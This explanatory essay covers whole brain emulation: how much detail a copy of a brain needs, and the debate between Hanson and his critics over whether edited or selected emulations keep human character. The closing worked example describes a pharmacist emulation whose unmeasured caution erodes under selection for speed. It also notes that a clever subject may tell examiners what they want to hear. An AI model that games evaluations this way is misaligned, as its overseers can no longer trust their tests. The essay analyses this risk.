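# Brain emulations: how closely they must copy a brain, and whether altered ones keep the same mind

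## What a brain emulation is, and what it means to behave like its source

A brain emulation is a proposed computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human brain. Science fiction has long used the idea under the name "uploading". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a detailed technical treatment, grew out of a workshop held in May 2007 by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. It describes the proposal as it stood then, which was to scan a brain's structure in fine detail and build from the scan a software model faithful enough to behave, on suitable hardware, in essentially the same way as the original.

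An emulation's source is the person or animal whose brain is scanned under a microscope. Its fidelity is how closely its behaviour and inner activity match those of the source. The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the workshop, calls an emulation an "em".

### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

Brains work largely through cells called neurons, which pass signals to one another. A typical neuron collects incoming signals on a tree of fine branches, its dendrites. When those signals push the voltage across the cell's membrane past a threshold, the cell fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a fibre called the axon to its synapses, the points where it meets other cells. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and learning changes their strength.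 Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, can spread more widely and change the responses of many cells at once, affecting mood, learning and perception. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of known neuromodulators at more than 200.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that a human brain has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. At about 100 bits to record each synapse's partners, strength, type and position, a human connectome would take up roughly two petabytes. The settings of the individual neurons, such as their firing thresholds, add less than a hundredth as much, so on this estimate nearly all the information in a scan lies in the wiring.

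Complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had fully checked the tracing of 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in that piece.

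### From scan to running model

Technicians would first fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image every section. This destroys the brain, but no method that spares living tissue comes near the required resolution. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, and the 2007 workshop settled on a scan with a resolution of 5 nanometres within each section and sections 50 nanometres thick.

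Software would then align the imaged sections, follow each cell from one section to the next, mark the synapses, sort the cells into types and assign numbers to all the properties the model requires. Sandberg and Bostrom rated this last step the hardest and least understood part of interpreting the images. Some properties can be inferred from shape. Synapses with a prominent thickening on the receiving side mostly excite the next cell, while those with a thin one appear to inhibit it. But many synapses are "silent" because they lack a receptor that working synapses have, and they look the same as working synapses in electron micrographs.

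Two kinds of evidence could fill such gaps. Newer microscopy swells the tissue in a gel so that dyes can pick out particular proteins at each synapse. Recordings from living brains show how neurons respond, and modellers can adjust a model's parameters until it responds the same way. But no recording has yet captured every spike from 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

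Finally, each neuron in the inventory gets its own model. Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* describes this "digital neuron" as a formula that takes in signals and outputs firing. Even a simple one has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable values. Each formula's output goes to the formulas of all the neurons downstream, and the computer updates the whole system in steps of a fraction of a millisecond. The running brain also needs a simulated or robotic body and some surroundings, since people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days.

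Emulating a brain does not require a theory of how it produces thought, so engineers might run a mind they could not explain. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowledge of detail (what the parts are and how each responds) from knowledge of function (why a piece of cortex is organised as it is), and argue that an emulation mainly needs knowledge of detail. Engineers would still need to understand the low-level biology well enough to know which measurements matter.

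The rules that govern the parts work at different speeds, and the difference matters for everything an emulation does after its first few minutes. Fast dynamics describe how neurons respond to signals over milliseconds to seconds. Update rules describe how synapses and cells change with experience. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes to hours, and the brain grows and prunes connections over days to weeks. According to the 2026 memo, biophysicists have known and tested the equations for fast dynamics for decades, but update rules depend on molecular machinery that they understand much less well. One reason is that the microscopes that resolve synapses densely enough destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same synapses at that resolution from one day to the next.

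Most brain models so far omit the update rules and hold the synapses fixed. Such an emulation could answer a question but could not form a lasting memory of the exchange. Its behaviour might stay plausible for only seconds or minutes, according to a guess in the memo.

### Emulation and simulation

In everyday use the two words are near synonyms. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve "simulation" for a model that reproduces a system's outward results and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the inner causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. They give a strict version in symbols. Let a system have an internal state x(t), which changes according to a rule f under the influence of inputs I, and which produces outputs O through a second rule g:

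x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. It simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition excludes a model whose outputs match only because someone shaped G to make them match. Because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, Sandberg and Bostrom accept a looser standard in practice, where the copy only has to stay within the range of what the original might have done.

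Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make up an answer, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation of the diarist would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

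Size alone does not make a simulation an emulation either. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. They simulated about five minutes of biological time at 1/120th of natural speed. Schons explains that the model's wiring was extrapolated from an MRI scan of the study author's own brain, and that MRI cannot show single cells. Schons adds that each neuron had on average 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The model therefore has almost none of that person's connections.

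Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum that a model must reach to count as an emulation, judged by features such as the accuracy of its connectome, its variety of cell types and its capacity to change with experience. They measure fidelity separately, by how well the model's predictions match the living brain, so a model could reach the minimum and still be a poor copy.

### What would count as success

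Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible achievements in levels. At the bottom are a "parts list", an inventory of everything in the brain at a given size scale with its properties and interactions, and a complete three-dimensional scan. Combining the two gives a "brain database", which has an entry for each object in a particular brain. The first level that runs as a simulation is the functional brain emulation, which shows basic activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep or the patterns of waking. Above it are the species-generic emulation and then the individual emulation. The top level has three forms: an emulation that can fill a social role, one that has the kind of conscious experience its source would have had, and one that continues the source as a person.

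Three of these criteria carry most of the weight in arguments about how emulations would behave.

A species-generic emulation shows the full range of behaviour typical of a human being, including the full capacity to learn. It need not resemble any particular person. Schons expects the first emulations to be of this kind, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many people to get enough.

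An individual emulation shows activity characteristic of one particular brain and is more similar to that brain than to any other. It should retain most of the source's memories and skills, and if the source was a familiar animal, people who knew the animal should recognise it. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds because it is comparative. Other people's brains may differ widely from the source's, so a copy could be wrong in many respects and still be closer to its source than to any of them. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say which measure of similarity to use, and a copy might be closest to its source in memories but not in temperament.

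A social role-fit emulation can fill a particular role and be accepted in it, for example by doing every task in a job that normally requires a human. In the extreme case, people who knew the source could not tell from the answers they received whether they came from the source or the copy. Luke Muehlhauser used social role-fit as his working definition of success in an interview with the neuroscientist Randal Koene, because it sets aside questions of consciousness and identity.

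Suppose a hospital pharmacist named Ines, who is slow, exact and rather sharp with junior doctors, has her brain scanned. The scan loses a good deal of fine detail, and engineers fill the gaps with typical wiring from other people. The resulting emulation can talk, take offence and learn a card game in an afternoon, but it does not know the names of Ines's children. It meets the species-generic standard but not the individual one. With training, it might still become a competent pharmacist.

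Now suppose the scan is excellent but the update rules are poor. The emulation asks after the children, tells Ines's stories the way she does and checks every dose twice. It is more like her than like anyone else. But it can't remember the name of a drug released after the scan, and within a year it is a danger in the pharmacy. Sandberg and Bostrom rank the individual emulation above the species-generic one, so they presumably expected it to learn normally too, but being more like its source than like any other brain doesn't guarantee that.

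In an awkward case between these, an emulation keeps Ines's memories and learns well but has lost a little of her caution. It fills prescriptions faster than she did, and the hospital is delighted with it. Her sister talks to it for an hour and says it is not Ines. The emulation can do the pharmacist's job, but anyone who hired it because they knew Ines was careful has made a mistake that may take a long time to show. Sandberg and Bostrom say it is not obvious how far success lower on the ladder would bring success in a social role.

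### How much detail the copy needs

A model of every particle in a brain would plausibly satisfy all the criteria for behaviour, but no foreseeable computer could run it. How much a practical model can leave out depends on scale separation, which means that a simpler summary can replace fine detail without changing what happens at the larger scale. Lasers have scale separation, so a physicist can predict how the light's main patterns grow and decay without following each atom. Computers also have it, so a program runs the same way whatever the individual electrons are doing. Turbulent fluids lack it, because small eddies can alter large ones.

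Sandberg and Bostrom treat scale separation in the brain as a key assumption that nobody had yet tested. Scale separation means that an emulation can leave out the details below some level and still reproduce what happens above it. That level might be the synapse, if a short formula for a synapse's effects could replace its chemistry. It might be lower, if concentrations of a substance could stand in for individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it less likely that an emulation could model small columns of cortex without their individual neurons. Some evidence also suggests that individual neurons matter, since experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron. If no such level exists above the atoms, emulation is infeasible in practice.

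To make the choices definite, they adapted an eleven-level scale from John Fiala, a workshop participant. Each level from 4 to 10 includes everything in the level before it and adds further detail.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing, with no neurons |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions, wired as is typical of the species |
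| 3 | Analog network population model | Neurons or groups of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing properties and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within parts of each cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active |
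| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell those complexes lie |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Level 1 needs little computing power but a deep understanding of what each part of the brain is for. Levels further down the table need less of that understanding but more data and computation. Near the bottom, the physics is simple and well known, but the amounts required become impossible.

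An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants hoped coarser models might be enough. Two others suspected the first emulations would need elements from levels 8 and 9, although later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once people had learned what could safely be left out. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one brain, and that a full account of what neurons compute would probably need level 6 or deeper. Others put the minimum for individual character at level 5. These were the opinions of a small group in 2007 (the acknowledgements name thirteen participants). Many of them were already interested in seeing emulation succeed, and they had no experimental evidence for these estimates.

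The same document lists features that a purely electrical model would miss. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very likely that an emulation would need to model neuromodulators and ion channels that were then undiscovered. They thought it somewhat likely that it would need to model chemicals that drift between cells and the growth of new neurons and connections, and possible that it would need to model glia, the brain's other main class of cells. They thought it very unlikely that a scan would need to capture the brain's electrical activity at the moment of death. People have recovered with their character intact after their brain activity stopped during near-drowning in cold water, which suggests that the brain's physical structure preserves character.

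Koene agreed with most of these estimates but told Muehlhauser that the 2008 document was not really a roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with scanning and neglected the problem of working out what an unfamiliar piece of brain does. His own approach is to draw a boundary around such a piece, record the signals that enter and leave, and find its input-output behaviour, which is the function that turns the incoming signals into the outgoing ones. This approach allows the level of detail to vary across the brain. Koene had what he called a hunch that an emulation would work mostly at one level and go deeper in some places.

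Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues do not say which level of detail is enough, and call this a central unresolved question that only experiment can settle. Their report concentrates on the ingredients researchers name most often: electrical activity neuron by neuron, the connectome, and molecular labels that distinguish types of cell and synapse. It also lists glia, hormones, neuropeptides and direct electrical junctions between cells, all of uncertain importance. The team proposes to gather every kind of data at once from individual worms, fish larvae and flies, and then find out which data a faithful model can do without. The level of detail also greatly affects how much computation an emulation needs. By the 2026 memo's estimate, a neuron model with separate compartments for its branches takes about 100 times the computation of one that treats the cell as a single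 point.

### Two questions and three views

Predicting how emulations would behave raises two questions. The first is how accurate a copy must be to act, learn and work as its source would. The second is whether the rest of the emulation keeps the source's character when someone changes part of it, through a drug-like adjustment, a replaced region or a merger with another mind.

Both concern what an emulation would do, remember and care about, which other people could in principle check. We can discuss them without settling whether the emulation would be conscious or whether it would be the same person as its source.

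Hanson expects emulations to remain recognisably human, because brains are so intricate that their owners could adjust them only slightly without breaking them. Others expect software minds to be altered so much, and so soon, that human psychology would no longer be a guide to them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes a problem that starts earlier, with the copying. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules could be coherent and familiar on its first day and still grow into a different person.

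## The view that emulations would stay human because brains are hard to change

The fullest account of this view is Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which assumes that engineers can make emulations cheaply, perhaps within a century, and works out the society that would follow. In that society, emulations do almost all paid work. They typically live in a few dense cities, run at about a thousand times human speed, and earn wages close to the cost of their hardware. Hanson reaches these conclusions by applying standard economics, psychology and sociology, which works only if emulations are similar enough to people for findings about people to apply to them.

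He argues that emulations would stay human because brains are hard to change. In his view, a model that captures how each type of brain cell handles signals will reproduce the behaviour of the whole brain. Engineers could build this model without understanding how brains think, but they couldn't usefully rearrange it without that understanding. Owners could copy, pause, erase or speed up an emulation, but could otherwise make only small adjustments. The emulated mind would therefore stay close to the mind it was copied from, and existing social science could predict its behaviour.

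In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson told the interviewer Andy Fitch that he assumes emulations are hard to modify. This is one of several simplifications he makes, as theorists do, to get definite results. In *Book Review* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes Hanson's estimate that, if his key assumptions hold, his analysis will usefully inform at least 30% of future situations.

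### From brain cells to a whole mind

Hanson compares making an emulation to moving old software to a new computer. Someone writes an emulator, a program that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and the old software can then run without anyone knowing how it works. For a brain, the cell models are the emulator and the scan supplies the software. If the models and the scan are good enough, Hanson told Fitch, the result has the same input-output behaviour as the brain and should approach a job exactly as its source would.

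If the cell models are exact, an emulation that starts in the same state as the original brain and receives the same input will behave as that brain would have. Each model cell sends the same signals as its original and moves to the same new state. Its neighbours therefore receive what they would have received in the living brain, and the match continues at every later step. The blog Cold Takes gives a version of this argument in which digital neurons replace a person's own neurons one at a time and the person's behaviour never changes. But the argument doesn't cover model cells that are only nearly right, and no existing model of a neuron is exact.

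The writer Tim Lee based his objection on this gap. He argued that one digital computer can emulate another because a designer has specified which details of the machine matter. Nobody wrote such a specification for the brain, so modellers have to guess what to leave out, and their small errors would compound as they do in weather forecasts.

Hanson answered Lee in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that brains evolved to process signals, and that any signal processor has to shield its signals from its countless other physical details. A circuit would be useless if every small vibration changed its output. The signals that matter, and the rules that link them, should therefore make up a tiny fraction of what physically happens in a brain, and a model needs only that fraction. Weather doesn't process signals, so it has no such shielding. Lee replied that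 biologists know a great deal about proteins but still can't compute in general how they fold. Hanson answered that protein folding doesn't process signals either.

This is an argument for scale separation, which Sandberg and Bostrom had treated as an untested assumption. It gives a good reason to expect some separation in the brain, but it doesn't show where the dividing line falls or how many signals lie above it. Hanson grants that nobody knows how many such signals there are.

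As evidence he cites artificial ears, which 200,000 people were using when he wrote the post, and which take over the ear's signalling without modelling its tissue. He adds that brains keep working after a blow to the head or while full of drugs designed to interfere with neurotransmitters. He accepts that someone with one artificial ear could probably tell it from the real one, and that people on drugs don't function quite as usual. But he thinks the equivalent of a human brain on mild drugs would be good enough for most jobs.

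Artificial ears and drugged brains are both imperfect comparisons for an emulation. An artificial ear feeds a living brain, which learns to interpret the signals it receives. In an emulation every part is a replacement, and a faulty signal can loop back to the cell that sent it, so errors can grow. A drugged brain keeps its own machinery for learning and recovers when the drug wears off, whereas a wrong rule for strengthening synapses stays in place and affects every cell of the type it was written for. Evolution may well have protected brains against blows, fevers and poisons while leaving them sensitive to kinds of errors that no animal has experienced.

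Good cell models may also need to include some processes that a purely electrical account leaves out. In a talk at a January 2025 workshop in Stockholm, posted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2025), the speaker stressed that these processes operate over periods from milliseconds to years. A modeller could not capture the slowest ones by recording a cell for a few hours.

The mild-drugs comparison also sets a lower standard than Hanson uses elsewhere. A copy meets it by being able to do a job, which is close to filling a social role. A permanently sedated copy of Ines, the hospital pharmacist, might meet it without approaching the work exactly as she does.

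### Why engineers could change so little

Hanson told the journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that emulations inherit their desires from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans". Spaghetti code is so tangled that a change in one place has effects all over the program.

A brain could be tangled even if the argument about shielded signals is right. Its signals could be shielded from its other physical details but still be tangled with one another, because one circuit may serve several purposes and each purpose may draw on many circuits. Engineers could then copy the brain accurately without being able to redesign it.

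Hanson still allows for tweaks, small changes that engineers can make without understanding how the brain works. Many would have effects like those of psychiatric drugs. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he suggests that emulations might suppress their sexuality with a tweak similar in effect to castration, perhaps one they could switch on and off. He also expects that engineers could enlarge or shrink particular brain regions. He thinks such changes would be more likely to weaken an inclination, such as one towards art, sex or parenting, than to remove a major human capacity. He expects the most entrenched features of the mind to last longest, including those that support social life and those that humans share with most mammals.

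Hanson allows for many tweaks. His forecast of very low wages applies once employers have a thousand scanned humans to choose from and a thousand useful tweaks, which can be paired in nearly half a million ways. So when he calls the set of tweaks "limited", he must mean that each one does little, as he told Fitch. Experiments would have to show whether many small tweaks add up to a large change or interfere with one another, but Hanson assumes the answer in advance.

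The claim that the brain is tangled was challenged in June 2016 in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a thread on extropy-chat, a mailing list for people interested in future technology. Hanson and Rafal Smigrodzki discussed whether engineers could extract a generic human brain from scans of many individual ones. Hanson asked readers to imagine having dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago, but only as object code, the version that machines run, without the source code that programmers write and read. He said that extracting one generic financial program from them would be very hard, and that brains present the same problem.

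Smigrodzki replied that brains, unlike object code, are modular, and that whole sciences exist to describe them. He added that a brain organises itself from experience according to a few principles, so an engineer would need to know only those principles, not the enormous detail they produce. His main evidence was the brain-machine interface, with which researchers have used a few hundred electrodes and some software to bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb. He thought that engineers with access to every cell of an emulation could keep a person's most important memories and attitudes and remove the clutter of age.

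Hanson replied to Smigrodzki that nobody had shown that brains are more modular than ordinary software, or that a few principles are enough without masses of other detail. He added that plenty of software learns from data too, and that old statistical programs would be just as hard to untangle. Programmers have long tried to rejuvenate ageing software by restructuring it, with limited success. In his view, one result with electrodes didn't change that, and it "just sounds like wishful thinking" to call the brain a different type of software that is far easier to modify.

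This is a fair reply to Smigrodzki, but it shows only that the brain's modularity is unproven. Hanson's claim that the brain is tangled also needs evidence, and in this exchange he offers only the analogy with software. Both men also generalise from a device, Smigrodzki from one at the brain's output and Hanson from one at its input. Neither device reveals much about the circuits between, where preferences and character presumably lie.

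Hanson's argument also depends on how long researchers remain ignorant of how to change a brain. Tom West, who commented on a critical review of the book at Econlib, could not imagine engineers emulating a brain without learning enough to remove its self-awareness and keep its intellect. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a self-awareness part that could be removed while the rest kept working. West agreed, but pointed out that researchers would have an endless supply of emulations to experiment on, so they might find useful changes by trial and error. Hanson expects the age of emulations to last only one or two calendar years, but thousands of years for the emulations living through it. He argues that their culture would adapt to its new conditions over those thousands of years, so he would have to explain why neuroscientists would learn so little about how to change a brain in the same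 time.

Hanson also expects emulations to keep familiar minds because most human habits are useful, which would matter even if engineers became skilled at editing minds. He makes this argument in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply on Overcoming Bias to Alexander's fear that employers would drug emulations into tireless single-mindedness. Workers who take breaks get more done, he argues, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. Love and sex help people form and keep relationships, and workers who build relationships often do better than those who focus only on their immediate task. Employers would therefore prefer to repair and reuse these parts of the mind. The argument is plausible for breaks but weaker for desires that have lost their purpose, and Hanson told Horgan that emulations would have some of those.

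### Who gets copied, and how they live

Hanson's emulated workers differ from average people mainly because employers choose whom to copy, and only slightly because of editing. Employers can copy their best worker as often as they like, so Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. He infers from research on productivity today that these workers would tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, calm, married, religious and at their best in the morning. They would work perhaps twelve hours a day.

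Training and age widen the gap. An employer can spread the cost of training one emulation over all its copies. Employers also have reason to take chances on trainees, because copies of a single outstanding one can fill thousands of posts. Most workers would have experienced fifty or more years of life, and Hanson expects them to be more trusting and composed, as older people are. He also thinks that wealth has weakened the values of farming societies, such as religion, hierarchy and hard work, and that wages near subsistence would bring them back.

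Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, thinks selection undermines Hanson's whole approach. In a June 2016 review on Econlib, he says Hanson usually argues that emulations will do what humans do in a given situation because they are copies of humans. Caplan objects that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. He expects them to pick the most "robot-like" people they can find, humble workaholics who have little life of their own and serve without complaint. In that case, most of Hanson's detail is roughly the opposite of what would happen. In a shorter Econlib post, Caplan adds that such emulations would differ only modestly from other artificial intelligence, and that discussing their love lives is silly.

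Caplan also expects owners to drive emulations with threats and pain. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that much research on motivation finds threats useful only for the most routine and physical work. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that this research covers workers who are free to quit, unlike Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. He argued that slave-owners have often had to mix threats with rewards because they couldn't tell what each slave was capable of and would have punished many who could do no better, whereas an owner of copies would know exactly what a copy can do.

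Hanson's evidence has a gap, since hardly any modern research on productivity covers people who cannot quit. It is less clear that owners would gain much from slavery. If wages barely exceed the cost of running an emulation, as Hanson predicts, owning one saves little compared with hiring it. Hanson also notes in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain. The first people scanned would then either expect their copies to be treated decently or have to be killed against their will.

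Hanson uses history to answer Caplan's point about docility. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and workers in rich countries now accept more open ranking and command than most foragers or farmers would have tolerated. Historians still understand these people by analogy with people today. Hanson concedes part of Caplan's point. He told Fitch that humans have already domesticated themselves, that schools and large organisations reward conformity, and that emulations would probably continue the trend and be less creative. He rejects only the extreme version, because the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots.

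A rough calculation supports Hanson here. A thousand sources out of eight billion people is one in eight million. If productivity follows a bell curve, those people are more than five standard deviations above the average, further than almost anyone psychologists have studied. Their other traits would be less extreme. Suppose docility has a correlation of 0.3 with productivity, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The chosen thousand would then average about 1.6 standard deviations above the norm for docility, a level that roughly one person in eighteen reaches. They would be noticeably obliging, but within the ordinary human range. The calculation assumes that the same correlation holds at the extremes. It also fails if owners select directly for obedience, as Caplan in effect predicts, because the chosen thousand could then be as unusual in obedience as Hanson's are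 in productivity.

The two economists tried to measure how much depends on this disagreement. Caplan took five random pages from three of the book's six parts and, in a post on his blog Bet On It called *Hanson's Predictions*, judged the book about 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of the 23 quoted passages and counted 12 disagreements in the remaining 19, or 63%. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's premise that emulations are robot-like, and without them the figure falls to 31%. The percentages measure how often the two economists disagree, not which of them is right. But the drop shows that much of the forecast depends on whom employers would choose to copy, even if nobody edits an emulation.

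### Lives that no human has led

Steven Poole, who reviewed the book for the *Guardian*, doubted that people would accept the conditions it describes. If someone told him they would copy his mind into a robot and then destroy his body, he would take it as a threat of murder, and emulations with human minds might react the same way.

Hanson replies in *How Culturally Plastic* that values have changed as much before. Farming brought marriage, property, war and inequality, all of which offended forager values. Industrial life would have scared or offended a farmer of a thousand years ago. Yet the main activities of each new era prevailed whenever old values conflicted with them. Starting an economy of emulations would also require only a few people willing to be emulated, and people vary enough for some to volunteer.

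This reply makes it more plausible that emulations would accept their lives, but it weakens the case for using human psychology to predict their behaviour. The more freely culture can reshape what people fear and want, the less we can learn from people today about emulations with a thousand years of their own history. The forecast then rests mostly on the economic argument that competition will favour whatever behaviour gets the most work done. Caplan sees human nature as largely constant and finds Shakespeare's characters at least as credible as modern ones. If he is right, human psychology is a better guide to emulations, but Poole's fear of being destroyed would also be harder to train away.

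Human psychology should be the most reliable guide to an emulation at the start, before it has new experiences, some of them unlike any a human has had. An emulation switched on the day after its scan would have its source's memories and habits, and Hanson told Fitch that it would remain recognisably the same person until new experience had changed it.

Running fast is probably the least strange part, because every process in the emulated brain speeds up together. An emulation among others of the same speed would notice little except that the outside world had become very slow. If it ran at a thousand times human speed, a person's ten-second delay in answering a question would feel like nearly three hours. Hanson expects emulations of different speeds to develop separate cultures, much as people do when they can't easily talk to each other.

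How emulations would live among their own copies is harder to predict. Hanson expects members of a clan of copies to trust each other more than families or identical twins do. But copies, unlike twins, would share one person's memories, including those of childhood and of deciding to be copied. Hanson told Fitch that he has struggled with how emulations would feel about their copies, because the relationship isn't much like any that people have now.

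Hanson calls a copy a "spur" if it starts work in the morning and ends or retires by the end of the day, and he expects spurs to do most of the work. He thinks emulations would see the end of a spur as something they had chosen not to remember, rather than as death. Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, quotes a passage comparing it to deleting a recent copy of a program, "a rather small loss" while other copies remain, but the reviewer questions this.

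Suppose the emulated Ines agrees to this. At eight o'clock a copy of her starts work, rested and willing, and thinks of the morning ahead as Ines might think of an evening she will be too drunk to remember. By five to twelve, the copy has noticed that one doctor keeps prescribing two drugs that should never be combined. It has written a note but doubts that anyone will take it seriously, and would like to stay to make sure someone does. It agreed to the arrangement before it had anything to lose, and now it has a reason to object because it shares the caution that made Ines worth copying.

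Hanson could answer that employers would stop copying Ines and choose somebody who ends the morning calmly. They might well find such a person, but not by studying living people, because nobody has ever been in that position. They would have to run copies of many people and watch what each copy did at 11:55.

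## The view that emulations would soon be altered beyond human psychology

People who expect emulations to soon be altered beyond human psychology mostly accept Hanson's claim that brains are too tangled for engineers to redesign. They argue that trial and error could still change emulations without that understanding. An employer who ran copies of many people and kept the calmest would only be selecting among existing human minds. But the employer could also change each copy slightly before running it, keep whichever did best, and make the next batch of changes to that one. After enough rounds, the workers might no longer resemble any human.

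### Search without understanding

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Carl Shulman, 2010) describes how experimenters could alter emulations by selection, without understanding how they work. Farmers bred faster horses and sweeter apples this way for centuries without knowing what a gene was, and evolution produced the human brain with no understanding. Shulman wrote the paper as a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

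Shulman's procedure begins with education. An experimenter makes thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, teaches them in different ways and tests them all. The best performers become the template for the next generation, and the experimenter deletes the rest to free their hardware. The same process would work for software changes that imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic differences. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive, and the experimenter needs only those.

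Copies would make unusually good experimental subjects. Volunteers in a drug trial differ so much that detecting a small benefit may take thousands of them. Copies started from the same saved snapshot of an emulation are identical until the experimenter changes something, so a much smaller trial could reveal the same benefit. But a result from copies of one person may hold only for that person. Shulman expects some discoveries to be specific to one mind and others to transfer to unrelated emulations.

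Alexander argues on Slate Star Codex that brain science today faces two obstacles: it is hard to work on a living brain without killing the person, and governments would object to anyone who tried. He thinks emulation would remove both, since an experimenter could restart any subject that died. He also expects tweaks to emulations to be stronger than drugs, because there is no body to harm and a tweak could act on only one small region. Employers could then give every worker the focus of a stimulant such as Adderall without most of its side effects. In a passage that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, Alexander predicts emulations "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman".

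In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon uses Hanson's comparison of the brain to spaghetti code but draws the opposite conclusion: "if evolution can try variations, so can we". She says that once editing starts, brains "can become inhuman fast", though she makes the remark in passing and doesn't estimate how fast. Her main subject is whether emulation would be a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and she thinks it probably would be.

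Hanson's argument that approximate cell models would be good enough gives some support to this view. If a brain still works with approximate cells, it should also work after many deliberate changes, which would give an experimenter more working copies to choose from. But those changes might not improve it.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants an emulated pharmacist who checks prescriptions faster, and starts from a saved state of Ines. In each round it makes, say, 10,000 copies and gives each a different small change, such as a slightly stronger response to one neurotransmitter in one brain region. Each copy then works for a day.

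The average change slows Ines down by 4.65%, and the effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. About 100 of the 10,000 copies therefore work faster than the template, the fastest by about 3%. The company makes that copy the next template and deletes the others.

If every round goes as well as the first, twenty rounds raise her speed by about 80%. They use 200,000 days of work, or nearly 550 years. At a thousand times human speed, with all the copies in a round running at once, the whole search takes about half an hour.

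The company measures nothing except speed. Suppose the changes also affect Ines's caution. Taken together they are as likely to raise it as to lower it, again with a standard deviation of 2%. But the changes that speed her up tend to make her slightly less careful, because checking a dose twice takes time. Let the correlation between the two effects be −0.3. The fastest of 10,000 copies typically lies 3.85 standard deviations above the average for speed, so its expected change in caution is:

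−0.3 × 3.85 × 2% = −2.3%

That is too small for anyone to notice in one round, but it accumulates.

| Rounds completed | Speed (measured) | Caution (not measured) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 116 | 89 |
| 10 | 134 | 79 |
| 20 | 181 | 63 |

If speed and caution had no connection, caution would drift randomly. After twenty rounds it would typically have moved about 9% up or down, which is 2% a round multiplied by the square root of 20. Among a hundred independent traits that nobody measured, about five would end up more than 17% from where they started, and nobody could predict which. Random drift is also an optimistic assumption. If most changes damage whatever they affect, untested traits will tend to weaken, and a loss of 1% a round compounds to 18% over twenty rounds.

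The company might not find out for a long time. If one prescription in 5,000 is dangerous and each copy checks 300 in a day, about 94% of the copies never see a dangerous one, and their caution brings them no benefit. The company could, and should, plant dangerous prescriptions in the test. That would protect Ines's caution about doses, but not necessarily her willingness to admit a mistake, unless somebody tested for that too.

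Selecting emulations for general intelligence would probably change their values as well. An experimenter can score a reasoning test, but it is much harder to test what a mind cares about, and a clever subject may work out which answers the examiner wants. Nobody knows which features of a brain hold a person's values, so nobody could keep those features fixed while changing the rest.

Some such shifts matter more than others. If Ines came to care a little more about speed and a little less about courtesy, she could still be both quick and courteous most of the time, but if she stopped caring whether patients lived, she would become more dangerous as she became more able.

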